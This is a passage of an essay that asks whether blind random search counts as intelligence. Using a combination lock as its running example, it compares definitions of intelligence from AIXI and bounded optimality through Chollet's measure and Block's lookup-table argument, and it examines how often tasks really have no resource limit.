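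A defender can answer that Wang's first argument assumes what is in dispute. Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether limited resources are a defining feature of intelligence, so asserting that they are won't persuade anybody who thinks otherwise. His point about yardsticks doesn't depend on that assertion, and it needs a different answer.

Hutter answers that ideals are useful even when nobody can reach them. In the podcast, he compares AIXI to the theory of perfect play in games, which programmers approximate by searching selectively and using rules of thumb. He and his colleagues approximated AIXI similarly, replacing the search for the shortest program with a data compressor and complete planning with random sampling. The resulting agent learned, without being told the rules, to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and Pac-Man. This shows that the ideal can guide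 the design of a working system, at least for small games, but not that good limited agents generally come to resemble AIXI, which Wang denies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but notes a significant gap between the theory and current practice.

Hutter also said that a good definition including resources would be more useful than his own, but that nobody had yet produced one that was even halfway satisfactory. This is difficult partly because a badly chosen resource clause can favour random search. Schaul and colleagues warn against dividing an agent's reward by the resources it uses, because "hyperactive" agents can then score well by acting randomly at enormous speed. On average, a random searcher trying a million codes per second opens the six-dial lock in one second, while a listener trying one dial position per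 second takes 33. Random search therefore wins if the measure counts seconds, even though it needs about 30,000 times as many attempts.

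## The view that limited resources are part of intelligence

Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that took account of resources, and researchers have proposed such definitions since at least the 1970s. Newell and Simon based theirs on search. In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, they described a problem as a generator, which produces candidates, and a test, which recognises a solution. A system with unlimited computing power could generate candidates in any order and still find a solution. Newell and Simon considered only systems whose computing power is small compared with the problem. Such a system can't try every candidate, so in their view it shows intelligence to the extent that it generates solutions early.

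Newell and Simon compared two generators that could solve 7x + 3 = 4x + 15. One produces numbers and substitutes each into the equation until both sides agree. The other subtracts 4x from both sides, subtracts 3 and divides by 3, which gives x = 4 without producing any wrong candidates. They considered only the second generator intelligent, even though it does almost no searching. In their view, a task is a problem because of the amount of search it would take without intelligence, so the amount a system actually does doesn't measure its intelligence. Chess grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches, while some chess programs of the time explored a million.

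This account doesn't always count against random search. If solutions are scattered without any pattern, nothing can guide a generator. Newell and Simon concluded that no system could then show more intelligence than another, though one might be luckier. Intelligence needs some order among the candidates, a system that can detect it, and a generator that responds to what the system detects. The six-dial lock has such order because its dials click. If the dials were silent, the listener could do no better than exhaustive search, which only halves the average number of attempts compared with random search.

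### Speed as part of the definition

Lenat and Feigenbaum include speed in their definition of intelligence in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Under that definition, random search must find an answer quickly to count as intelligent, even when the task sets no resource limit.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's main example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory readings. The formula C₂₀H₄₃N has 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14,715,814, and rules for reading a mass spectrograph cut them to 1,284,792. Basic chemical principles left 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance left just one. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that one could instead speed up a blind search 43 million times by using that many processors, but they preferred to ask chemists for their knowledge.

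Yet the blind search on 43 million processors would also find an adequate solution rapidly, so it seems to meet their definition. They clearly meant to credit knowledge, but the definition mentions only speed. The definition also makes intelligence depend on the observer, since the search space only has to look immense. They acknowledged this by joking that intelligence was in the eye of the "(uninformed) beholder". The listener seems to pick one code out of a million unless the observer can also hear the clicks and so sees a routine.

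Kurzweil's definition in Legg and Hutter's collection requires the best use of limited resources. Read strictly, it excludes the listener as well as the random searcher. A listener who could tell which dial had clicked could turn all six at once, stopping each as it clicked, and would need only about nine attempts on average instead of 33. Few people would call the slower listener unintelligent for not thinking of this.

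### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings with insufficient knowledge and resources. This definition depends on the system's situation rather than its speed. Whether knowledge and resources are sufficient depends on the problem. A system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem, and sufficient resources if it has enough to run that procedure.

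Wang requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open to new tasks. A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory. Working in real time means that tasks can arrive at any moment and that answers lose value with delay. Openness means that the system can't refuse a task because it is unfamiliar. This last requirement goes beyond Simon's idea of limited rationality, because a system can have limited resources and still accept only tasks it can already handle. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang says that most AI systems work this way, with resources that are limited but sufficient for the goals they attempt.

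Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to prepare for the future. He counts the attempt rather than the result, so a reasonable adjustment is still adaptive if the future turns out differently. He doesn't count evolution as intelligence, because its changes arise independently of experience and later experience determines which survive. Random search works the same way, since each draw is independent of earlier failures and the checker keeps whatever works.

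Random search therefore fails Wang's definition with or without a limit on attempts. If there is no limit, the searcher has sufficient knowledge and resources, so Wang would call what it does computation. If the lock allows only 60 attempts, the searcher's resources are insufficient, but it doesn't adapt. A listener who already knows about the clicks is also just computing, because turning each dial until it clicks is a fixed procedure that never takes more than 60 attempts. Whoever first worked out what the clicks meant comes closer to meeting Wang's definition.

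One could object that any system that solves a problem must have had sufficient knowledge and resources. Wang replies that they were insufficient when the system started, which is when it had to decide what to do. He adds that his assumption describes a system's overall situation, so an intelligent system can still face easy tasks. This answers the objection, but it also means that we can't tell from one lock whether an agent is intelligent.

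Joseph Chen reports in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that 56% of respondents in a survey of experts endorsed Wang's definition, more than endorsed any of the eight others. Chen considers adaptation too broad a criterion because tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing, and viruses that infect several species also adapt well. But Wang's definition excludes many such cases because it counts only adaptation within a single system's lifetime, and the tardigrade's toughness evolved over many generations.

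Wang judges a definition of intelligence partly by how well it fits ordinary usage, and doesn't claim that rival definitions are false. He observes that people don't usually call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility. He also says that every intelligence test he knows has an explicit or implicit time limit. This is some evidence against Legg and Hutter's claim that people ignore resources when they judge intelligence, although a test may have a time limit simply for the examiner's convenience.

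### Limits that random search can live with

Every real agent has limits, but that doesn't by itself rule out random search. According to *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, physical limits prevent an agent from holding a complete copy of the world, so it needs a compressed model. But a random searcher that tries one code per second needs hardly any memory, computing power or information from the lock, and still succeeds in 11.6 days on average. A tight enough memory limit even favours random search over exhaustive search, which needs a counter.

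A limit excludes random search only if it applies to the total resources the search uses, as a deadline or a price does. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), computer scientists usually separate whether a result meets its specification from the resources used to produce it, whereas an agent continually has to decide how much computation, money, risk and human attention to spend on choosing its next action. A task with no resource limit specifies only what result is required, so a random searcher never has to decide whether another attempt is worthwhile.

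### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define mathematically what it means to do well with limited resources. They are dissatisfied with "calculative rationality", the property of eventually returning the choice that would have been right at the start. A chess program can have this property and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Random search with a checker is similar, since it eventually returns a good enough decision.

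Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment. It is no better as a standard, because computation takes time and no real machine can meet it in a complex environment. Choosing the best sequence of computations for each decision does not help either, since that choice also takes computation and may be harder than the original problem.

Russell and Subramanian's alternative is to judge whole programs. Let M be a machine, E a set of environments with their probabilities, and V(l, M, E) the expected value of what happens when M runs program l. The bounded-optimal program is

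l* = the program l, among all those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E).

For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. At least one of these programs must have the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. The standard is therefore always achievable, although finding such a program may be extremely hard. A program that would find the perfect move only after its clock ran out scores badly.

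In the simplest version of their model, each procedure has a quality q, which is the expected reward if its answer came immediately, and a running time t. Under a fixed deadline, the best procedure is the highest-quality one that finishes in time. If each second reduces the reward by c, the best procedure is the one with the highest q − ct.

An uncertain deadline can change the ranking again. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures whose qualities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and whose running times are 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the first ten seconds. The 7-second procedure meets the deadline 30% of the time, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure meets it half the time, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If there were no deadline and no penalty for taking longer, the 7-second procedure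 would be best.

The same reasoning applies to the six-dial lock. The table shows the average net value of opening it when the contents are worth $500, calculated from average running times.

| Conditions | Random search | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour, one attempt per second | −$56 | $499.98 |
| $2 an hour, a thousand attempts per second | $499.44 | $500.00 |
| Time is free, or attempts are infinitely fast | $500.00 | $500.00 |

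If time costs c per second and each searcher makes s attempts per second, the listener's advantage is

c × 999,967 / s.

The listener does better than random search whenever time is penalized and attempts take time. If c is zero or s is infinite, random search ties with the best program. If a hand still has to turn the dials, an infinitely fast computer removes the listener's advantage only if it can first search an accurate model of the lock. Bounded optimality therefore excludes random search only when resource limits affect the outcome.

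Even when resources are limited, whether random search is the best program depends on the machine. If a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal for it, whatever it does. Random search could be the best program for a very simple machine, but nobody would conclude that the machine was intelligent. Russell and Subramanian's proposal avoids this case by characterising AI as the study of bounded optimality in complex environments with reasonably powerful computers. They acknowledged that this characterisation might not last.

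### Random sampling as a response to limits

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun go further in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, where they model a limited agent's decisions as random search. An agent that worked out the best use of its limited resources would face a harder problem than an agent without limits, because it would have to consider the limits as well as the original decision. To avoid this paradox, they have the agent sample options at random, remember the best so far, and take that one when its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits.

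In their example, an urn holds ten balls numbered 1 to 10. The agent draws m times, putting each ball back after drawing it, and receives the highest number drawn, in dollars. The chance that one draw is at most v is v/10, so the chance that all m draws are at most v is (v/10)ᵐ. The average payment can be calculated from these probabilities.

| Draws | Average payment | Chance of having drawn the 10 |
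|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | 10% |
| 2 | $7.15 | 19% |
| 5 | $8.79 | 41% |
| 10 | $9.51 | 65% |
| 20 | $9.87 | 88% |

The second draw adds $1.65 on average, while draws 11 through 20 together add only 36 cents. If each draw costs 10 cents, an agent that fixes the number of draws in advance does best with nine and nets $8.53 on average. In Ortega and Braun's example, which has ten unequally likely values and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best number is about 35.

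Simon's stopping rule does better than fixing the number of draws in advance. On average, an agent that stops at the first 9 or 10 makes five draws for 50 cents and receives $9.50, so it keeps $9.00. It still draws at random, but it uses what it has drawn to decide when to stop.

Ortega and Braun also describe limited choice without mentioning draws. Let p₀(x) be the agent's initial probability of choosing option x, and U(x) the option's value. After deliberating, the agent chooses x with a probability proportional to

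p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)).

When β is zero, deliberation changes nothing. As β grows, the agent becomes more likely to choose the best option. Ortega and Braun show that β plays much the same role as the number of draws. The formula also gives the best trade-off between the expected value of the choice and the information needed to change the initial probabilities, and a higher β gives that information less weight. In the example with ten balls, going from no preference to choosing the 10 with certainty takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

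This kind of sampling makes sense for an agent that knows nothing about where the good options are, as in Newell and Simon's case where solutions follow no pattern. Ortega and colleagues add that the agent can check many options in parallel, because it can judge whether each one is good enough without looking at the others. They also note that the amount of work depends on the share of good options, not on how many options there are. If one in a hundred is good enough, random search takes about a hundred draws on average, whether there are ten thousand options or ten billion.

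A resource limit alone therefore doesn't make random search unintelligent. With 60 attempts and a silent lock, drawing codes at random is almost as good as anything else. Random search looks foolish on the clicking lock because it ignores the information in the clicks. Ortega and Braun's model explains little about how an agent comes to use such information. It takes the initial probabilities as given, so an agent that starts out certain of the right code needs only one draw, however it learned the code.

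### Learning from limited experience

The AI researcher François Chollet made that missing step the core of intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. For one task and one course of training, the central part of his formula is

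generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge built into the system, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty measures how much a solution that works in new situations differs from the simplest one that worked in training. The full formula weights this ratio by the probability of each successful course of training and by the value of the skill, then averages the results over a chosen range of tasks.

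In an example of generalisation, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but fails if −0.1 also turns out to be "true". A system that stored both examples and copied the nearest one would label −0.1 correctly. The stored examples take up more space than the rule, but they prepare the system better for cases it hasn't seen.

Chollet put priors and experience in the denominator because developers can give a system skill at any one task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC, a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, to control for both.

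Opening one lock shows no intelligence under this formula. Once a system has found the code, it can dial it again, so the generalisation difficulty is zero. Random search also scores zero on a series of locks with different codes and no limit on attempts. It can open all of them before training starts, so it has no skill to acquire, and its slowness does not affect the score.

Random search does better when it looks for programs instead of codes. Suppose a system sees three examples of a puzzle and generates random programs until one fits all three. A second system with the same priors studies the same examples and writes the same program in a minute. Chollet's formula gives both the same score, even if the first took a million years, because it doesn't count computing time. He observes that people usually want sufficient performance for as few resources as possible, but his formula counts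 only knowledge and experience as resources.

Chen objects to defining intelligence as learning efficiency for several reasons. Studies suggest that children learn better than adults, so by this definition human intelligence would decline with age. Some AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly, which would make them far more intelligent than people. One student may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes fast, and it isn't clear which is more intelligent. Chen adds that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing resources.

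Chollet's formula resolves some of these problems. Adults bring far more knowledge to most tasks than children do, and the formula adjusts for it. Memorising items involves little generalisation, so it earns little credit. The uneven students are harder to rank, because the formula compares them at a chosen level of skill. A different level could reverse their order, and Chollet calls the choice subjective. The claim about unlimited data seems mistaken, since Chollet counts experience against the learner. The claim about computing is more accurate, though he leaves computing time out of the formula rather than assuming it is infinite.

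### Useful structure

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, defines intelligence as the "resource-bounded capacity" of an adaptive system to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness. The paper measures capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the probability of achieving the goal, averaged over a range of environments. Efficiency is the useful information the system gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. Information is useful only if it is about something relevant to the goal, so a large table of random entries doesn't make a system intelligent.

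Djordjevic gives an example with three agents that receive two binary signals in each of eight training rounds. One signal determines the right action and the other is irrelevant. The first agent learns to follow the relevant signal, the second memorises all four combinations of the signals, and the third memorises only the irrelevant signal. The first two make no mistakes in training and each gains one bit of useful information, but the first dissipates 16 units of energy and the second 24, where a unit is the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. The third also dissipates 16 units but gains no useful information. In a test on 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information, the first agent scored 1.00 for capability, the second 0.54 and the third zero.

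If a lock allows unlimited attempts, random search opens it with probability one, so it has perfect capability by this measure. But it keeps no information about the lock while it searches, so it has no useful structure and doesn't meet Djordjevic's definition. More time or energy wouldn't change that. The listener starts with useful structure, which is the knowledge that a click marks a correct digit.

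## The view that the procedure itself decides

Djordjevic's definition depends partly on what an agent keeps inside it. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that every definition of intelligence must consider the agent's internal processing. He defended psychologism, his name for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them might be intelligent.

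If Block is right, random search can be unintelligent however well it performs and however few resources it uses, so ruling it out doesn't require a deadline or a penalty for each attempt. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than someone else, so he would ask whether random search has any intelligence at all.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's target was the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He considered all the conversations that someone could type in an hour. Their number is huge but finite, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might do this by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list and works as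 follows:

1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge answers, and the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences.
4. It picks one of these at random, types the fourth sentence, and carries on in the same way until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that conversation. Block thought that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it.

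Block's point about the programmers doesn't apply to random search. The random searcher stores no codes, and its builder need not know the code of any lock. If it proved an open conjecture by drawing random lines of logic, nobody could say that a programmer had thought of the proof first. Posting on an internet forum as NedBlock (2010), Block explained that his programmers wouldn't have to think of every theory a judge might mention, because going through every possible string of letters would cover them all. Exhaustive search would fill in the judge's half of the table, and the programmers would only have to write the replies. With random search and a checker, people don't have to supply the answers either.

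In a footnote to his paper, Block imagined the same machine coming into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. It would not be repeating anyone's thoughts, but he held that it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". This argument applies to random search, which only draws and checks candidates and so is at least as elementary.

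Block couldn't say how much processing is enough. He suggested that the missing "richness" might have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He didn't think he needed a full account, since anyone can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive without having a better one. He also didn't require the processing to be like ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just like people but had very different psychological mechanisms.

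Without such an account, though, it is hard to say whether the listener counts as intelligent. A simple device could follow the listener's routine with processing hardly richer than drawing and checking. A defender of Block's view can credit whoever worked out what the clicks meant, as under Wang's definition. The routine itself would then be no more intelligent than random search, however much faster it is.

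### Lucky success and capacity

Before introducing the table, Block improved the definition he meant to attack. If intelligence just meant passing a Turing test when someone gives it, a machine that typed at random could count as intelligent through luck. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes the same point with monkeys at typewriters in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), and adds that longer or repeated tests only change the odds of a lucky pass.

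Block first replaced the requirement of passing a single Turing test with a disposition to respond sensibly to whatever the judge says. But an intelligent person who is paralysed or prefers to seem stupid lacks that disposition. He therefore required a capacity instead, meaning that the system would respond sensibly if certain internal conditions held, such as working muscles or a wish to take part.

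A capacity is more than a mere possibility. In Block's example, surgeons in some possible world have given Jimmy Carter, the former US president, a womb, but this doesn't give the actual Carter the capacity to bear children. Similarly, a random searcher might open the six-dial lock on its first attempt, but it doesn't have the capacity to do so.

Shieber showed how a test can separate capacity from luck. Say that an agent has a capacity if it would succeed in at least half of all possible cases, and that it succeeds in more than 75% of k cases chosen at random. The probability that an agent without the capacity would do so well is less than

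e^(−k/16).

The probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 cases and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. If each case were a new six-dial lock with a limit of 60 attempts, random search would open almost none of them, but with no limit it would eventually open them all.

Random search, then, does seem to have the capacity to open the lock when the task sets no limit. It will find any code with probability one, and luck affects only how long this takes. One could object that a real searcher wears out. If it lasts for 100 million attempts, it will almost always open a six-dial lock but has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a twelve-dial lock. Its capacity to open the larger lock may then seem no more real than Carter's capacity to bear children.

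But people idealise themselves in a similar way. Block discusses the linguist Noam Chomsky's claim that people can understand sentences of any length, if one ignores boredom, limited memory and death. Block is willing to accept such claims, but points out that stating them requires describing the mechanisms inside a person. Claims about what random search would eventually do also depend on its mechanism. Nobody could wait long enough to see it open the twelve-dial lock, but we know that it eventually would because we know how it works.

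Requiring a capacity for intelligent behaviour excludes the lucky monkeys but not random search on a task with no resource limit. Block's lookup table also has this capacity, and he used it to argue that no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence. His case against random search therefore has to rest on how little processing the search does.

### Tables too large to exist

Block estimated that an hour's conversation could go in about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. According to Block, the philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of the argument in 1978 by proposing an extra condition, that an intelligent system must behave sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies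 the work. This condition would exclude random search as well as the table. Each extra dial multiplies random search's average number of attempts by ten, but adds only 5.5 to the listener's.

Block answered that the condition concerns how a system works inside, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until it finishes the task, brute force can sometimes qualify. For example, at a thousand attempts per second, random search opens the six-dial lock in about 17 minutes on average. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also work only on small enough problems.

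In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Dennett objected that the example works only because people imagine too simple a case and then draw the obvious conclusion. The same may be true of Block's table, which is easy to picture as something like a telephone directory.

In *Fast Thinking* (1987), Dennett argued that speed matters too. He compared two systems running the same program, one made of beer cans and string and a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one could guide a body through the real world. But he measured speed against the surroundings, so if everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. On a task with no resource limit, nothing that matters changes while the searcher works, so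 Dennett's argument from speed doesn't count against random search there.

Shieber accepted that Block's machine is logically possible, but calculated that less than a minute of conversation would expose a real one. He started from a generous estimate that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible conversations exceeds that capacity after roughly 670 characters, or 140 words. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 800 words would be enough. Shieber proposed that an agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

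This rules out the table for practical purposes, but it doesn't rule out random search, which uses time where the table uses memory. A machine could generate random strings, check each one, and send the judge the first sensible reply. It would need memory only for its checker and one string at a time. If the checker is compact and the judge will wait forever, the machine meets Shieber's condition.

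### A score based on description length

The physicist Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns the complaint about stored answers into a score, which he calls intelligence density:

log N / C.

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help shorten the description of the other. C is the length of the system's full description, including its program and stored data but not the working memory it uses while running.

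A table scores badly because each new answer adds a whole entry to C but barely raises log₂ N. Choi's version of Block's machine stores a 100-word reply for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations. Log₂ N is about 1,300 and C is about 10⁴⁰³ bits, so the score is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. By contrast, a program of about 800 bits can multiply numbers of any length. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so its score is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its score grows without limit as the problems get larger.

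The outputs don't have to be correct to count towards N. Choi treats correctness as a separate question and concedes that a source of true randomness technically meets his criterion for knowing. A pseudo-random generator doesn't, because each of its outputs determines the next. Requiring correctness would exclude pure noise but not random search with a checker, whose final outputs are correct.

Suppose a program has to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give some large number. It draws two numbers greater than 1 at random and multiplies them, repeating until the result matches and both are prime. This program needs only a few more instructions than the multiplication program, and it works on numbers of any length. Its score therefore grows without limit, while the lookup table's score is near zero, and by Choi's criterion the program knows how to factor such numbers. A faster method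 that needed a longer program would score lower. Choi accepts this kind of trade-off and treats speed as a separate matter.

### Blind variation and selection

Some theorists have seen random trial as the source of intelligence. In the late 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four connected units that kept itself stable by trial and error. When a reading left its safe range, the machine switched to another from a list of random settings, and it kept switching until the readings settled. Ashby argued in 1956 that problem solving is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection. A random source will produce any answer if it runs long enough, so the hard part is picking out the right one.

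In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea to knowledge in general. He argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation followed by the selective retention of what works. He knew that people usually take shortcuts instead of trying things blindly, but he thought the shortcuts were knowledge that earlier blind variation had produced. On this account, the listener can open the lock in 33 attempts only because someone once fiddled with locks without knowing what the clicks meant.

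Evolution is the standard example, with mutation as the blind variation and survival and reproduction as the selection. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home, because nearly all pigeons inherit that ability. They do speak of species-level intelligence that developed through evolution, but Wang's definition excludes it.

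Evolution also differs from plain random search because the survivors pass on most of what worked. The six-dial lock shows how much this helps. A searcher who spins one dial at random until it clicks, leaves it there, and moves on to the next needs an average of ten spins per dial, or 60 for the whole lock. A searcher who spins all six dials every time needs an average of a million attempts. Both spin blindly, so the entire gain comes from keeping partial successes, which would be impossible if the lock were silent. Evolution is therefore good evidence for what blind variation can do when it builds on earlier successes, but weaker evidence for random search, which starts afresh each time.

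Odrzywołek (2026), in *Diversity of EML-type operators*, makes the bolder claim that the source of genuinely new knowledge is "always brute-force search in disguise". The EML operator takes two numbers, x and y, and returns eˣ − ln y. Together with the number 1, it can reproduce all the standard functions of a scientific calculator. A program found it by searching through candidate operators and then through formulas built from them.

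Odrzywołek grants that people think it pointless for a student to solve an equation by trying one whole number after another. Teachers expect an algorithm instead. But the algorithm had to come from somewhere, and Odrzywołek points out that a search could also go through possible algorithms. Once the search had found a good one, people could use that algorithm forever.

The discovery of EML shows that brute force can find something new and surprising, but not that all discoveries come about this way. Odrzywołek's research on brute-force methods went back to 2009, and for a decade it only rediscovered known results. The paper that reports EML also gives a formula for recovering eˣ from a related function, and describes that formula as far beyond the reach of direct enumeration. Calling the reasoning behind that formula a disguised search can't settle whether the listener or the random searcher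 is intelligent, because if all reasoning is search, the description applies equally to both.

Campbell's account leaves a similar gap. Even if all knowledge began with blind trials, the trials need not have been intelligent, just as a chess player's early blunders were not skilful even if much of the player's later skill came from them.

### Whether the intelligence is in the checker

If selection is the hard part, the intelligence might lie in the checker. A random searcher's draws contain no information about which decisions are satisfactory, so the checker has to supply all of it. Selecting the one code in a million that opens the six-dial lock takes about 20 bits of information, and the lock supplies all of them.

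How much the checker has to understand depends on the task. The lock needs only a bolt that moves when the dials line up, but the machine that types random strings in private needs a checker that can recognise a sensible reply to any remark on any subject. Unless it looked up each string in Block's table, that checker would have to follow a conversation about as well as a person does. It would deserve the credit for the machine's replies, much as an editor would for finding one good line among a million random ones.

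The search for EML falls between these cases. Odrzywołek decided to look for a single operator that could replace all the others, and the program found it by comparing numbers to many digits. Such comparisons can produce false matches because computers round numbers, so the program supplied only candidates. A long series of numerical and symbolic checks followed, and people did much of this work, some of it by hand.

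A checker can verify an answer it could never have found. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from their product can be very hard. When random search finds them, neither drawing numbers at random nor multiplying them takes much understanding. Someone who wants to credit the checker with intelligence would have to call multiplication intelligent, or accept that the answer came without any intelligence.

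The listener depends on the lock for the same 20 bits, but makes better use of it by getting them one dial at a time. So relying on a checker can't be what makes random search unintelligent.

It also matters who supplied the checker. A locksmith set the lock's code, and logicians wrote the rules that a proof must follow, so one can trace some of the intelligence in those searches to people. In evolution, the checker was whether animals survived. Nobody supplied it, and nobody decided beforehand that pigeons should be able to find their way home. Anyone who thinks the checker always holds the intelligence must either attribute intelligence to the pigeons' environment or accept that their homing ability arose without intelligence. Block's view allows the second option, because an elementary process could produce a creature whose own processing is rich enough for intelligence.

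## How often a task really has no resource limit

People who judge intelligence by success alone disagree most sharply with people who include limited resources in its definition when a task has no resource limit, so it matters how common such tasks are. Someone who says "open this lock" mentions no limit, but would seldom be as satisfied if it were opened in a billion years as if it were opened this afternoon. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson (2020) points out that every task takes some time and energy, as does thinking. That alone doesn't give every task a resource limit, since using more time or energy may not make the outcome any worse.

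### Limits that nobody states

*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) describes a robot that delivers packages around an office building during an eight-hour working day. A route that takes nine hours to travel is useless, and so is one that takes nine hours to work out, even if the robot's instructions set no limit on either. The deadline can also come from outside the task. Thórisson's example is doing the dishes before noon, a limit that anyone can add or drop without changing what counts as a clean dish.

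Death sets a deadline when nobody else does. Suppose that someone inherits a locked safe and decides to try random codes, one a second, day and night. Block remarks that even if medicine removed any upper bound on the human life span, the probability of escaping a fatal accident forever would be zero. The reasoning that guarantees the heir's success therefore guarantees the heir's death too, and what matters is which comes first. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that the heir dies before the next one, the chance of ever opening the safe is about

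p / (p + d).

With a constant risk of death and 50 years left on average, the heir has a 99.9% chance of opening a six-dial safe but only about a 1 in 600 chance of opening a twelve-dial one.

Even if a searcher survives, a late result may be worth less. Suppose a buyer who could earn 5% a year elsewhere is deciding what to pay today for a locked safe with $500 inside. If the safe has nine dials and the buyer tries one random code a second, the wait averages 32 years. Averaged over all possible waits, the $500 is worth about $196 today. With twelve dials, it is worth 32 cents. A buyer who could hear clicks would open either safe in about a minute and could offer nearly the full $500.

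Checking a randomly drawn decision can take far longer than drawing it. A programmer choosing among software settings might need ten minutes to test each one. A computer could draw a million settings in a second, but testing them one after another would take 19 years.

Other tasks allow only one attempt. A gem cutter can't put a rough diamond back together after splitting it, so a random search for where to split it would need a new diamond for each attempt.

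Rivals also impose limits. Hansson and Mayer imagine a general choosing which of two colonels should draw up a battle plan. One promises a brilliant and safe plan in three days, while the other can produce a somewhat risky one in under three hours. If both plans already existed, the general would almost certainly take the brilliant one. But if the enemy may attack tomorrow, the three-day plan could come too late. If a random searcher and a listener raced to open the six-dial lock, making attempts at the same rate, the random searcher would win about once in 30,000 races.

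Even without a rival or a deadline, the searcher's time usually has other uses. Thórisson mentions grading student assignments before noon to leave the afternoon free for writing a paper. The grading may not be due for a week, but every extra hour spent on it leaves one less for the paper. Hansson and Mayer describe a similar choice in dollars. One method takes 35 minutes to find a solution that costs $7,500 to carry out, and another takes two weeks to find one that costs $1,250. The slower method saves $6,250, so it makes sense only if the two weeks are worth less than that to the searcher.

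These examples show that a task can have an unstated limit, but not what share of tasks have one, and nobody seems to have counted. The hardest limit to avoid is competing uses of the searcher's time. Even a task with no deadline, no rival and no risk of damage is limited if the searcher has something better to do.

### An agent that doesn't mind waiting

Hansson and Mayer doubt that an agent with unlimited resources and no concern for how much it uses is solving a problem at all. They argue that such an agent doesn't care about computation time, so it must not care whether it ever finds a solution, and a procedure that never ended would satisfy it. They therefore don't regard its behaviour as directed at a goal. They are more interested in an agent that also has unlimited resources but prefers, other things being equal, to use less. Every extra second makes the outcome slightly worse for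 that agent, so its tasks do have a resource limit.

The argument doesn't justify treating a late answer as no answer. An agent can be indifferent between getting an answer tomorrow and getting it in a billion years, and still prefer either to no answer. If a lock gives the same reward no matter when it opens, then under Legg and Hutter's formula random search earns the full reward, while a procedure that never ends earns nothing.

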